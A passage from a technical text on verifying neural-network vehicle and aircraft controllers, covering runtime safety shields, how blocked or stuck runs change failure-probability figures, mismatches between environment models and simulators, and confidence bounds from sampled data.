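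They then used NCubeV to search for every state in which braking would keep the car safe but the network chose an action that violated the rules. The search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from representative points in these regions. They found 538 crashes when the front car followed the simulator's usual traffic model, and braking could have prevented all of them. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car braked hard. These counts are not failure rates, because every simulation started in a region where the network was known to choose an unsafe action.

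The crash rate comes from 1,000 sampled runs, each starting from a state that met the safety requirement. In these runs, the front car braked hard, and the controlled car had only the weakest braking that its specification guarantees. Under the network's control, the car crashed in 996 runs. The network had performed flawlessly in the usual traffic, where cars in front rarely brake hard. It had also been trained with the strongest braking, so it had learned to rely on more braking than the specification guarantees.

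Prebet and colleagues repeated the test with two safeguards, a monitor that replaces an unsafe action with a fallback and a shield that selects the network's most likely action among the safe ones. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs. The formal proof explains this result but does not fully guarantee it, because the simulator still departed from the model, for instance by occasionally producing speeds outside the permitted range. They also had to relax the shield's check that traffic behaves as in the model, because the original check would have turned the shield off in most states.

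They trained a second network that should have been safer. It was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and was trained in traffic where each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision. They set the weakest and strongest braking to the same value, 5 m/s². The new network completed 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in a search that covered up to five cars. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the usual traffic and 8,713 with hard braking.

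The two results are compatible. If one start in 10,000 led to a crash, a batch of 1,000 runs would miss all such starts about 90% of the time, whereas NCubeV searches the whole set of permitted starts.

In 181 of the cases in the usual traffic and 40 of those with hard braking, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, contrary to the proof that this would keep it safe. The cause was the simulator's time step. The simulator uses the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. If a program uses the speed at the start of each step, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 41 metres to stop at ten steps per second, instead of the exact 40. At 100 steps per second, the error is only 10 centimetres. With a finer time step, the car no longer crashed during emergency stops, but the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost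 all of these cases, so the time step did not explain the network's failures.

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct throughout and adapted the simulator and the networks to it. Their conclusion asks whether this was justified or whether they should have built a different model. In the case of the time step, the error was clearly in the simulator, because it and the model are meant to follow the same equations of motion, and smaller steps solve those equations more accurately.

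The meaning of "brake" is harder to settle because both versions are reasonable designs. If the network in the intended car sends a target speed to a cruise control, the simulator is closer to reality and the model should change, but if the network operates the brakes directly, the specification is right. Prebet and colleagues followed the specification because it defined the action explicitly, which was sensible for a challenge with no physical car. However, they verified two networks of their own, so their results do not show whether the supplied networks are safe. Verifying those would require adding the target speed to the model's state and the low-level controller to its equations, since the same "brake" can slow the car or accelerate it, depending on the target speed.

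## What happens when no action is permitted

A shield is a run-time component that blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high. The shield in the highway study chose among the safe actions, so it needed at least one. In some states, a shield may block every action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call these stuck states. A machine in a stuck state still does something, even if it only rolls on. This default action is what it does whenever the controller gives no permitted or usable action.

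Default actions have other causes too. An input check can reject a blurred image before it reaches the network, like the guard in an earlier taxiing study, which retries and then aborts. A policy stored as a table may have no entry for a state that its developers never expected. The network's output can also come too late. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a switch for this case. If the next observation has not arrived within a set time, the switch hands control to a simpler controller, for example one with fixed rules for keeping distance. Another condition, such as the state of the road, determines whether the simpler controller keeps control. Because the default here is a whole second controller, the paper's model of the switch includes both the time limit and the rule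 for handing control back.

Engineers who compute or estimate a failure probability have to decide what a blocked step means. They can

- end the run and count it as safe,
- end the run and count it as a failure,
- drop the run from the sample,
- repeat the last action,
- carry out a fixed fallback action, or
- lift the shield and carry out the network's own choice.

### One guard, seven figures

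Suppose that a guard at Edge blocks every action with probability 0.1, independently at each step, and otherwise lets the vehicle correct. If a blocked run ends and counts as safe, one step from Edge leads to Centre with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, to Off with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and to a stop with probability 0.1. The recursion for Edge becomes

e(k) = 0.81 × c(k−1) + 0.09

and the one for Centre stays the same. This gives c(2) = 0.009, c(3) = 0.0171 and c(10) = 0.070. If blocking counts as failure, the 0.09 becomes 0.19 and the ten-step figure is 14.8%. The other conventions give results in between:

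| When the guard blocks every action | Ten-step failure figure from Centre |
|---|---|
| End the run, count it as safe | 7.0% |
| Drop the run | 7.6% |
| Fall back to "correct" | 8.0% |
| Lift the shield | 8.0% |
| Fall back to "hold" | 11.6% |
| Repeat the last action | 11.6% |
| End the run, count it as failure | 14.8% |

Lifting the shield gives the same figure as falling back to "correct", because the network chooses "correct" at Edge. Repeating the last action is the same as holding, because the vehicle can only reach Edge or stay there by holding.

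All the figures except the one for dropped runs fit one formula. Within ten steps, 7.0% of runs fail before the guard has ever blocked them, and the guard blocks another 7.8% at some point. Let h be the probability that a run fails in the steps that remain after its first block. Then

failure probability = 7.0% + 7.8% × h

Counting a stop as safe sets h to 0, and counting it as failure sets h to 1. These two values give a lower and an upper limit on the failure probability for every possible default, which helps when nobody has yet chosen one. With "correct" as the default, h is about 13%, and with "hold" it is about 58%. The formula can also show whether the vehicle meets a requirement when the exact value of h is unknown. The vehicle meets a limit of 10% if at most 38% of blocked runs go on to fail, and it misses a limit of 5% whatever the default is.

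Assuming that each block is independent of the last suits a guard that reacts to random camera noise, but a shield that calculates its answer from the state gives the same answer until the state changes. If a block lasted until the vehicle left Edge, falling back to "hold" would give 14.0% instead of 11.6%, because a vehicle that held and stayed at Edge would have to hold again.

### Dropped runs

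An engineer who discards the blocked runs is estimating a conditional probability. Out of 10,000 runs, about 703 fail without a block, 782 contain a block, and 8,515 finish safely without one. Dropping the 782 leaves 9,218 runs, and 703 / 9,218 is 7.6%. In symbols,

P(failure | no block) = P(failure and no block) / P(no block) = 0.0703 / 0.9218

The 7.6% is the vehicle's failure rate in runs where the guard never intervenes. A passenger wants to know how often the vehicle fails in all runs, including those the guard blocks. The 7.6% would be the same whether 13% or 58% of the blocked runs failed.

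Dropping the blocked runs also biases the sample. All of them visited Edge, the only state from which the vehicle can go Off, so the remaining runs include too many uneventful ones. If the guard blocked every action at Edge, the engineer would drop 61% of the runs, none of the others would fail, and the estimate would be 0% for a vehicle that may be very dangerous. A script that skips any run ending in an error message can introduce this bias by accident.

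Model checkers use separate queries for unconditional and conditional probabilities. An example in Storm's documentation simulates a die with coin tosses. The probability of rolling a one is 1/6. A second query, with the condition written after two vertical bars, gives the probability of a one given that the roll is one, two or three, which is 1/3.

### Dead ends in PRISM and Storm

A modeller may represent a blocked vehicle by a state with no outgoing transitions, called a deadlock. The PRISM manual page *Loading And Building A Model* explains that PRISM by default adds a transition from each deadlock back to itself and logs a warning, since deadlocks are sometimes modelling errors. The blocked vehicle then stays where it is forever and never reaches Off, so the usual ten-step query for Off returns 7.0%. The modeller has counted every stop as safe without stating that assumption. The command-line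 switch `-nofixdl` makes PRISM report an error instead. This was the default in older versions, so the same file can produce an error in one version and a probability in another.

PRISM also has a label, `"deadlock"`, for finding these states. With it, the modeller can ask for the other extreme:

`P=? [ F<=10 ("off" | "deadlock") ]`

For the vehicle, this returns 14.8%. Running both queries shows at once how much depends on the default.

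Storm prints the number of deadlock states whenever it builds a model. In an example from the documentation of its tool for models with unknown parameters, Storm reports 5 deadlocks among 135 states and continues the analysis. A count above zero means that some runs have no defined continuation, so readers should check it. The probability of reaching Off is the same whether a program adds a self-loop or lets the run end, because neither leads to Off.

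How we count a stopped vehicle can matter when the question is about success. The vehicle has a 93.0% probability of staying out of Off for ten steps if a stopped vehicle counts as staying out, and an 85.2% probability of driving for all ten. Subtracting these from 100% gives 7.0% and 14.8%, and a report could give either as "the failure probability".

### Absolute and relative shields

How often a shield blocks everything depends on how it measures risk. For an action a in state s, let σ(s, a) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy could still achieve after that action, within a chosen number of steps called the lookahead. An absolute shield permits the action if this risk is at most a fixed threshold λ:

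σ(s, a) ≤ λ

A relative shield compares the action with the safest one available in the same state. In the version that Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and permits the action if

δ × σ(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

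At Edge, the immediate risk is 10% for correcting and 50% for holding. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 permits only "correct", and so does an absolute shield with a threshold of 20%. If the road is icy, correcting fails 60% of the time and holding fails 90% of the time. The absolute shield then permits neither action, but the relative shield permits both because 90% is less than twice 60%.

A relative shield always permits at least the safest action. But as Scarbro and colleagues point out, even that action may be entirely unsafe, so the shield cannot guarantee anything about the whole run. An absolute shield limits the risk of each action, but it can create stuck states and even let the vehicle drive into one. With a threshold of 5% and a lookahead of one or two steps, the risk of holding at Centre is well below the threshold. Yet holding there leads to Edge one time in ten, and at Edge both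 actions exceed the threshold even on a dry road.

### A theorem with two conditions

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for absolute shields. If the agent always takes a permitted action, its probability of failing within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The theorem requires that the agent always knows its true state, starts in a safe state with at least one permitted action, and never reaches a stuck state.

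The proof tracks g(t), the probability that after t steps the run has not failed and has a permitted action available. Initially, g(0) = 1. Under a permitted action, the probability of avoiding failure over the lookahead is at least 1 − λ, so the next state is safe with at least that probability. Since the run never reaches a stuck state, each safe state it reaches has a permitted action. Each step therefore multiplies g by at least 1 − λ, so g(n) is at least (1 − λ)ⁿ and the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

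The risk compounds over steps, which also weakened the per-step guarantees for the four-legged robot. Even a threshold of λ = 0.01 gives a bound of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4% over 100 steps.

No better general formula is possible with the same information. For example, a state may have one action that is perfectly safe and another that fails with probability λ and otherwise changes nothing. The shield permits the risky action because σ is calculated assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A controller that picks the risky action at every step fails with exactly the probability in the bound. A longer lookahead may well make a particular system safer, but it doesn't change this result, so the lookahead does not appear in the formula.

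The condition on stuck states does not specify how often a run gets stuck or what the machine does then. Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck has no general limit below 1. For example, suppose the threshold is 1% and an action leads 99% of the time to a state where the only available action has a risk of 1.01%, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The average risk is 0.99 × 1.01% = 0.9999%, so the shield permits the action, and 99% of runs that take it are stuck one step later.

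A short lookahead can also leave the shield with no action to permit. If a car needs seven steps to brake and the shield looks only five steps ahead, the car may be unable to avoid a wall by the time the wall is within the lookahead. A longer lookahead or a different threshold may remove these stuck states in a particular system. An engineer has to compute the probability of reaching a stuck state on the actual model, and Scarbro and colleagues recommend doing so before deployment.

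### Taxiing by camera

Scarbro and colleagues tested a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. A neural network estimates the aircraft's state from each image. There are 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The controller can choose to go straight, left or right. The aircraft carries out the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

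Because the network's position estimate is sometimes wrong, the shield uses conformal prediction, which replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states. The set is large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set, so a set with several states can leave no permitted action even if each state has an acceptable one. For example, an image may leave unclear whether the aircraft is far left and pointing left or far right and pointing right. The aircraft must turn right in the first case and left in the second, so the shield blocks every action.

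The researchers collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them (825) to set the size of the sets and another 825 to count how often each set occurs in each true state. They put these frequencies into a PRISM model and varied three things:

- the coverage, which was 95%, 99% or 99.5%
- the threshold λ, which was 30%, 20% or 10%
- the way the agent chose among permitted actions, which was the worst choice, a random one or the safest one.

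The analysis covered up to 30 steps of each version. A stuck run ended in a separate state from a failed one, and PRISM computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing all the steps. The study did not cover what the aircraft does after getting stuck. It might take another picture, go straight, stop or alert a human.

Higher coverage made failures rarer but stuck runs more common. At 95% coverage, the shielded agent was unlikely to get stuck, and it completed its runs more often than a baseline agent with single estimates and an ordinary shield. At higher coverage, it was very likely to get stuck, so it completed fewer runs than the baseline. A stricter threshold also led to more stuck runs.

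The lower failure probabilities at high coverage are hard to interpret because the reduction comes partly from blocking bad actions and partly from ending runs early, and a run that has ended can't fail later. Scarbro and colleagues say this about the settings with many stuck runs. Their failure probability corresponds to the vehicle's 7.0%, and one minus their success probability corresponds to its 14.8%. In the worst-case version, PRISM finds the worst choices for each of the three probabilities separately, so the three values may belong to different behaviours and need not add up to 100%.

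The theorem does not cover these experiments, because the agent no longer knows its true state. Even if it applied, it would provide little reassurance, because with the strictest threshold, 10%, its upper bound on the probability of failure over 30 steps is 96%. The coverage guarantee also applies to single images rather than whole runs. If misses were independent, a network with 99% coverage would leave the true state out of its set at least once in 26% of 30-step runs. The 99% holds only for images like those used to set the sizes of the sets. Those images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft visits some positions much more often than others. The researchers leave this problem to future work.

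PRISM calculates exactly from the frequencies it receives, but those frequencies are estimates from a sample. If the 825 test images are spread evenly, each of the 15 states has about 55. An error that occurs in 1% of images from one state would be missing from that state's 55 test images more than half the time, and the model would then assign it a probability of zero.

### Shields that always leave an action

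Two papers from 2026 avoid empty shields by building a default action into the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library built on Storm that adds shields to common training software. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. If no action meets the library's absolute threshold, the library labels the state "dangerous" and the pre-shield permits the action or actions with the lowest risk. A post-shield checks the action after the agent has chosen and replaces a blocked one with a user-defined fallback, such as braking, doing nothing or taking the safest available action.

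With this rule, the vehicle always has an action, so the model has no dead ends. But the threshold is no longer an upper limit on risk. At a threshold of 5%, Edge is a dangerous state, so the shield permits "correct" as the least unsafe action. The vehicle then fails within ten steps with probability 8.0%. Pranger and Könighofer write that a shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". For thresholds above zero, that claim can hold only for single actions in states that are not dangerous, because small permitted risks add up over a run.

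In one experiment, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept falls during training to a small number, while an unshielded agent kept falling in even after it had learned to reach the goal. In another experiment, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the threshold was zero. With that threshold, the guarantee does cover the whole run, provided the start is safe and the lookahead is unlimited. A zero-risk action leads only to states from which some policy never fails. That policy's next action also has zero risk, so the shield always permits at least one action.

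Heck and colleagues want a guarantee that covers the whole run but allows some risk. They first prove that a shield with such a guarantee has to block some behaviour that is safe enough. Suppose a run reaches one of two states with probability 0.5 each, each state offers a safe action and one that certainly fails, and the failure probability may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states meets this limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the state the run didn't reach. To keep every policy within the limit, it has to block the fatal action in at least one state, and this interferes with a policy that takes the fatal action only there and already met the limit.

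Heck and colleagues build shields that take the history of the run into account. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe. It is safe, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield that allows no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best, adds up the extra risk taken so far, and permits only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. It blocks few actions, but its guarantee is weaker. Heck and colleagues also build shields step by step from recorded histories, permitting more behaviour as long as the failure probability of every permitted policy stays within the limit. These shields were much more permissive in the experiments and kept the full guarantee, but they can need very large sets of histories.

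In all of these, the shield replaces a blocked choice with the safest actions in that state, so it always returns an action. The guarantee requires that the limit is achievable from the start. For the vehicle, a limit of 10% over ten steps is achievable because the safest policy fails with probability 8.0%. That leaves about two percentage points for riskier choices. If the vehicle drifts to Edge in its first step, holding there once would raise the total to 12.2%, so a shield with the full guarantee has to replace "hold" with "correct". This vehicle cannot meet a limit of 5%, whatever default the shield uses.

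### Stopping on the ground and in the air

When no action is permitted, the machine may not take the action that is safest in the model. Many systems instead stop or hand over to a human, and whether the run then counts as safe depends on the machine.

For a taxiing aircraft, there is a good case for not counting a state with no permitted action as a failure. Scarbro and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a stuck system will abort or return to manual control if it can, and they see a stuck state as an early warning. The aircraft can brake, and once stopped, it won't leave the taxiway, so a pilot or a tug can take over without hurry. Counting such stops as failures would treat a harmless delay like a crash. It would also make the guard look harmful, because the vehicle's failure figure would rise from 8.0% without the guard to 14.8% with it.

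An aircraft needs distance to stop. If it is taxiing at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it rolls another 25 metres, and if it is near the edge of the taxiway and pointing outwards, it can leave the taxiway while braking. It may also come to rest across a runway or in front of another aircraft. A model that ends the run at the moment of the block omits these outcomes. It also rewards excessive blocking, since a guard that blocks every action from the start has a failure probability of zero but never moves the aircraft. A low failure probability is therefore informative only alongside the share of runs that stopped.

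The argument for counting a stop as safe fails for aircraft in flight, because an airliner can't stop in the air. It continues on some course while a pilot takes over, perhaps in the middle of a manoeuvre. In the collision-avoidance model of Katz and colleagues, a collision can occur only when the countdown reaches zero. If a guard blocked all nine advisories with 20 seconds left and the calculation ended the run there as safe, it would leave out the only moment when the aircraft could collide. A guard that always blocked would therefore produce a verified collision probability of zero, even for two aircraft on a collision course.

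Counting every block as a collision gives a sound upper bound, but it may be very loose, because most pilots warned 20 seconds ahead would probably avoid the other aircraft. A better model continues the run after the block, using stated probabilities that the pilot responds late or in the wrong direction. The value of h is then an explicit assumption about the pilot, which engineers can test in a flight simulator.

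## When the environment models differ

The environment model is the assumed behaviour of everything outside the controller, including, for example, a pilot's late response. Two teams that agree on the network, the meaning of its output and the default action can still get different numbers because they assume different environments.

Engineers simplify the environment so that a verifier can calculate with it. They describe the machine's motion with a few equations or a table of moves. They draw a new random disturbance at every time step, although a real gust of wind lasts for several steps. Other agents may follow fixed probabilities, like the intruder in the collision-avoidance study, or do anything within stated limits. Sensors often report the exact state, as the vehicle's do. A simulator can include sliding tyres, long gusts, drivers who react to one another and sun glare on cameras.

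Whether the simulator or the formal model is harsher depends on what each assumes, and a more detailed simulator can be the milder of the two. In the highway study, the formal model allowed the front car to brake hard at any moment, but the front car rarely did so in the simulator's usual traffic.

### From one drift probability to a range

Suppose the simulated road is more slippery than the verified one, and the vehicle drifts from Centre to Edge with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The recursion for Centre becomes

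c(k) = 0.8 × c(k−1) + 0.2 × e(k−1)

and the one for Edge stays the same. The ten-step failure probability rises from 8.0% to 14.5%. A model checker that reports 8.0% and a simulator that reports about 14.5% are both right about their own roads.

If an engineer knows only that the drift probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the failure probability lies between 4.2% and 14.5%. A model checker can calculate this range with an interval MDP, which gives transition probabilities as intervals, as in Bacci and Parker's bounds for random policies. For the upper bound, it uses the least favourable probabilities at every step. For the vehicle, the least favourable drift probability is always 0.2, because Edge is more dangerous than Centre however many steps remain.

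The intervals can come from data. If the vehicle drifts in 100 of 1,000 observed steps from Centre, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the drift probability is 8.2% to 12.0%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding ten-step failure probabilities are 6.7% and 9.4%. An engineer who estimates several probabilities has to divide the permitted error among them, as with repeated tests.

Intervals make a bound looser than necessary when the unknown quantities are linked. Suppose a lightly loaded vehicle drifts with probability 0.2 and its corrections fail 5% of the time, while a heavily loaded one drifts with probability 0.05 and its corrections fail 20% of the time. The ten-step failure probability is 7.4% with the light load and 8.4% with the heavy one. An interval model allows any drift probability from 0.05 to 0.2 and, separately, any correction failure rate from 5% to 20%. Its worst case combines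 a drift probability of 0.2 with a correction failure rate of 20%, which gives a bound of 27.3%, although neither load produces that combination.

Interval models also need many probabilities, because each possible move between cells has its own lower and upper limit. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate the next value of each state variable separately, which leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate and store. On their test systems, this raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points compared with an ordinary interval model, and used up to 23 times less memory. The method assumes that the disturbances to different variables are independent. A gust that pushes a vehicle sideways and turns it at the same time would violate that assumption, unless a change of coordinates separates the two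 effects.

### Replacing a camera with a table

A camera is harder to model than a slippery road, because nobody can write down the probability of every image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids modelling the images. It studies an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a simple controller then goes straight or turns left or right.

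They sorted the positions into five bands across the taxiway and the headings into three categories, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. For each true category, they counted how often the network reported each of the others. For the headings, the counts give these rates:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
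| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading from the tables, the controller uses them to pick an action, and the aircraft moves to a new band and heading. Since every choice now has a probability, the result is a Markov chain. Its size doesn't depend on the number of weights in TaxiNet or pixels in a picture.

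Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. The network estimates the position correctly with probability 0.842 and wrongly estimates that the aircraft points left with probability 0.304. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so both occur with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, and the controller then turns right to correct an error that doesn't exist. Other combinations of estimates raise the total probability of a right turn to 0.266. After the turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, the heading that the network estimates least accurately.

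A run fails if the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to compute the probability of each kind of failure, for a chain with a run-time guard and one without. The guard checks values inside the network against rules that predict a bad estimate. It rejects 1,983 of the images, or 17.9%. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten in a row the system aborts.

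The study plots its probabilities without printing the values, but it does print the model. Multiplying the tables through from a start on the centre line gives:

| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Either, within 3 moves | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Either, within 29 moves | about 47% | about 27% |

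The guard helps because the network is more accurate on the images that pass. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 76% for headings and from 62% to 66% for positions. Almost all the runs that leave the taxiway within three moves do so on the right. Either kind of failure ends the run, so an aircraft that has turned too far can't later be counted as leaving the taxiway, even if it is heading for the grass. The failure probability is therefore the sum of the first two rows.

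The 47% is the model's failure probability, and the Boeing aircraft's could be higher or lower. The model's moves are coarse and deterministic, so one right turn from the centre line always moves the aircraft one band to the right. Unlike the cells in a verified bound, the bands do not include every behaviour of the continuous aircraft. Comparing the columns is more informative, because both have the same simplifications.

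The probability of aborting also depends heavily on the assumption that pictures are rejected independently. The model gives each new picture a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the ten rejections in a row that cause an abort have a probability of about 1 in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this very small probability as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But a shadow that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine as well. If pictures from the same spot were either all accepted or all rejected, the system would abort at the first step with probability 17.9%.

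### How certain the table is

The error rates are estimates from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. They used a program called FACT, which treats the error rates as unknowns and derives a formula for the failure probability from them. It uses the number of images behind each estimate to calculate a confidence interval for each rate, then searches within those intervals for the formula's lowest and highest values. The resulting intervals for the failure probabilities were narrower with the guard than without it.

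PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a model with 29 moves, but FACT did not get beyond 3 moves within two hours. To get that far, the researchers had to remove from the model any errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading a position on the far left as one on the right. None of the 398 images from the far left produced that error, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 0.75%. In a smaller test with two moves, keeping the unseen errors in the model made very little difference to the interval, though rare errors have more opportunities to matter in longer runs.

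More images would narrow these intervals, but only around the error rates for that kind of image. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes that the conditions the aircraft will meet never change and that the images are representative, independent samples of those conditions.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) has separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network read 964 bright images correctly, and for another 44 it gave the right position but one particular wrong heading. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621, so that error was more common than the correct answer. A single table for both kinds of image would average the error rates, and the average might not be accurate for either.

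### Errors that last

An average error rate also does not show how errors are correlated over time. Suppose the vehicle's sensor misreads Edge as Centre on 20% of visits, which makes the controller hold. If the readings are independent, the ten-step failure probability is 15.3%, the same as for the network that chose "hold" at random with probability 0.2.

Now suppose the sun shines into the camera in 20% of runs. In those runs the sensor misreads Edge on every visit, and otherwise it makes no errors. The failure probability is 17.7%, the same as for the network that sampled its action at Edge once per run. An engineer who places the vehicle at Edge many times, in the same mix of weather, measures a 20% error rate in both cases.

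Lasting errors are more dangerous here over ten steps, but the order changes with the horizon:

| Steps from Centre | Independent errors | Errors throughout 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 29.6% | 29.9% |
| 30 | 41.5% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 84.0% | 67.9% |

Lasting errors make the affected runs fail quickly, after which further errors do no more harm. Independent errors are spread over all runs and eventually make most of them fail. Neither assumption is therefore the cautious choice at every horizon. A better model includes the weather in its state and has a separate error table for each weather condition, which requires labelled images from each.

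### A limit on the divergence

Sometimes an engineer knows only that two environment models are close and wants to know how far apart their failure probabilities could be. For two distributions p and q over the next state, the usual measure of difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

d(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

At Centre, the two roads have the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

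If the distance is at most ε in every state under the controller's action, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. At Centre, it is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. An engineer running both models side by side can use the overlap to draw the same next state for both with probability at least 1 − ε. Each model on its own still follows its correct probabilities.

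The two runs start together, so they are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. As in the comparison of two controllers that mostly agree, the failure probabilities can differ by no more than the probability of a separation, so the limit is

1 − (1 − ε)^H

For the vehicle, ε = 0.1 and H = 10, which gives 65.1 percentage points. The actual difference is 6.4.

The formula treats a separation as if one run always failed and the other never did. On the road, a separation only means that one vehicle has drifted to Edge and the other has not. On the more slippery road, the vehicle takes about 7.2 of its first nine steps from Centre on average. One in ten of these has an extra drift compared with the original road, and each extra drift raises the chance of failing later by about nine points. Multiplying 7.2 by 0.1 and by 8.9 points gives the 6.4. (A drift in the tenth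 step comes too late to matter.)

No smaller limit holds for all pairs of models, because some pairs reach this one. If one model never fails and the other fails with probability ε at every step, their failure probabilities differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

Results of this kind are known as simulation lemmas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a classic version, which it credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). That version bounds the difference in total reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before:

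difference ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² × average distance

The average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the models, so a large mismatch in those it rarely visits adds little. But the average is multiplied by a large factor. With γ = 0.9 and an average distance of 0.09, the limit is 16.2, although the total reward cannot exceed 10.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces much of this excess to adding up distances step by step, which lets the calculated error grow without limit. Tracking the overlap instead keeps the error between 0 and 1, as in the derivation above. For the vehicle, adding the distances would give 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 100 percentage points.

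*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) gives a version of the limit for systems where changes can happen at any moment. For a time t, the limit is 1 − e^(−qtε′), where q is the rate of steps and ε′ combines the permitted differences in the two chains. The exponential comes from averaging the limit for k steps over the random number of steps taken by time t. With an average of one step per second, ten seconds and ε′ = 0.1, the limit is 63.2 percentage points.

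To guarantee that the failure probabilities differ by at most one percentage point over ten steps, ε must be about 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring even the single drift probability to that precision with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million observed steps from Centre. Measuring the failure probability directly to within one percentage point takes 18,445 runs of ten steps, or about 184,000 steps. For a short horizon and a machine that can safely be tested, counting failures therefore takes fewer steps than proving that the model is accurate. The lemma is more useful when engineers want to use one measurement of the environment for many controllers.

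### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Another approach measures the mismatch in metres or degrees and designs a controller that can tolerate it. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) compared simple equations of motion with a detailed simulator. For each state x and input u, they sought an upper bound γ(x, u) on the difference between the two predictions after one step. With such a bound, a controller that keeps the simple model safe against every disturbance up to that size also stays safe in the simulator.

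The researchers ran both models from a grid of states and inputs and trained a small network to output the gap function γ. To cover the points in between, they added a margin based on how fast the network's output and the difference between the models can change. For a wheeled robot, this margin was about 0.2 metres with the study's constants, almost twice the largest gap the network had learned. A controller designed with the equations alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function brought it safely to its target. The guarantee depends on limits on the rates of change, which the researchers estimated from finite data.

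That method assumes that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) took an earlier controller designed with this assumption and tested it in a simulator with random noise. A small robot had to reach a target between obstacles, and it collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. They then calculated a new gap function from 1,000 repetitions at each grid point, and the resulting controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

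The study's 95.95% guarantee is a confidence level for the gap function, not the share of safe runs. The gap function covers only the simulator's average next state, so the theorem concerns the expected trajectory. That trajectory can be safe when individual runs are not. For example, if half the runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path may pass between them. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave guarantees for individual trajectories to future work.

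The confidence level also needs a correction. The theorem requires every estimate on the grid to be accurate at once, but the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the error for only one state and input at a time, and it does not divide the permitted error among the estimates. For individual runs from the tested start, the simulation provides better evidence than the theorem. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the collision probability with 95% confidence.

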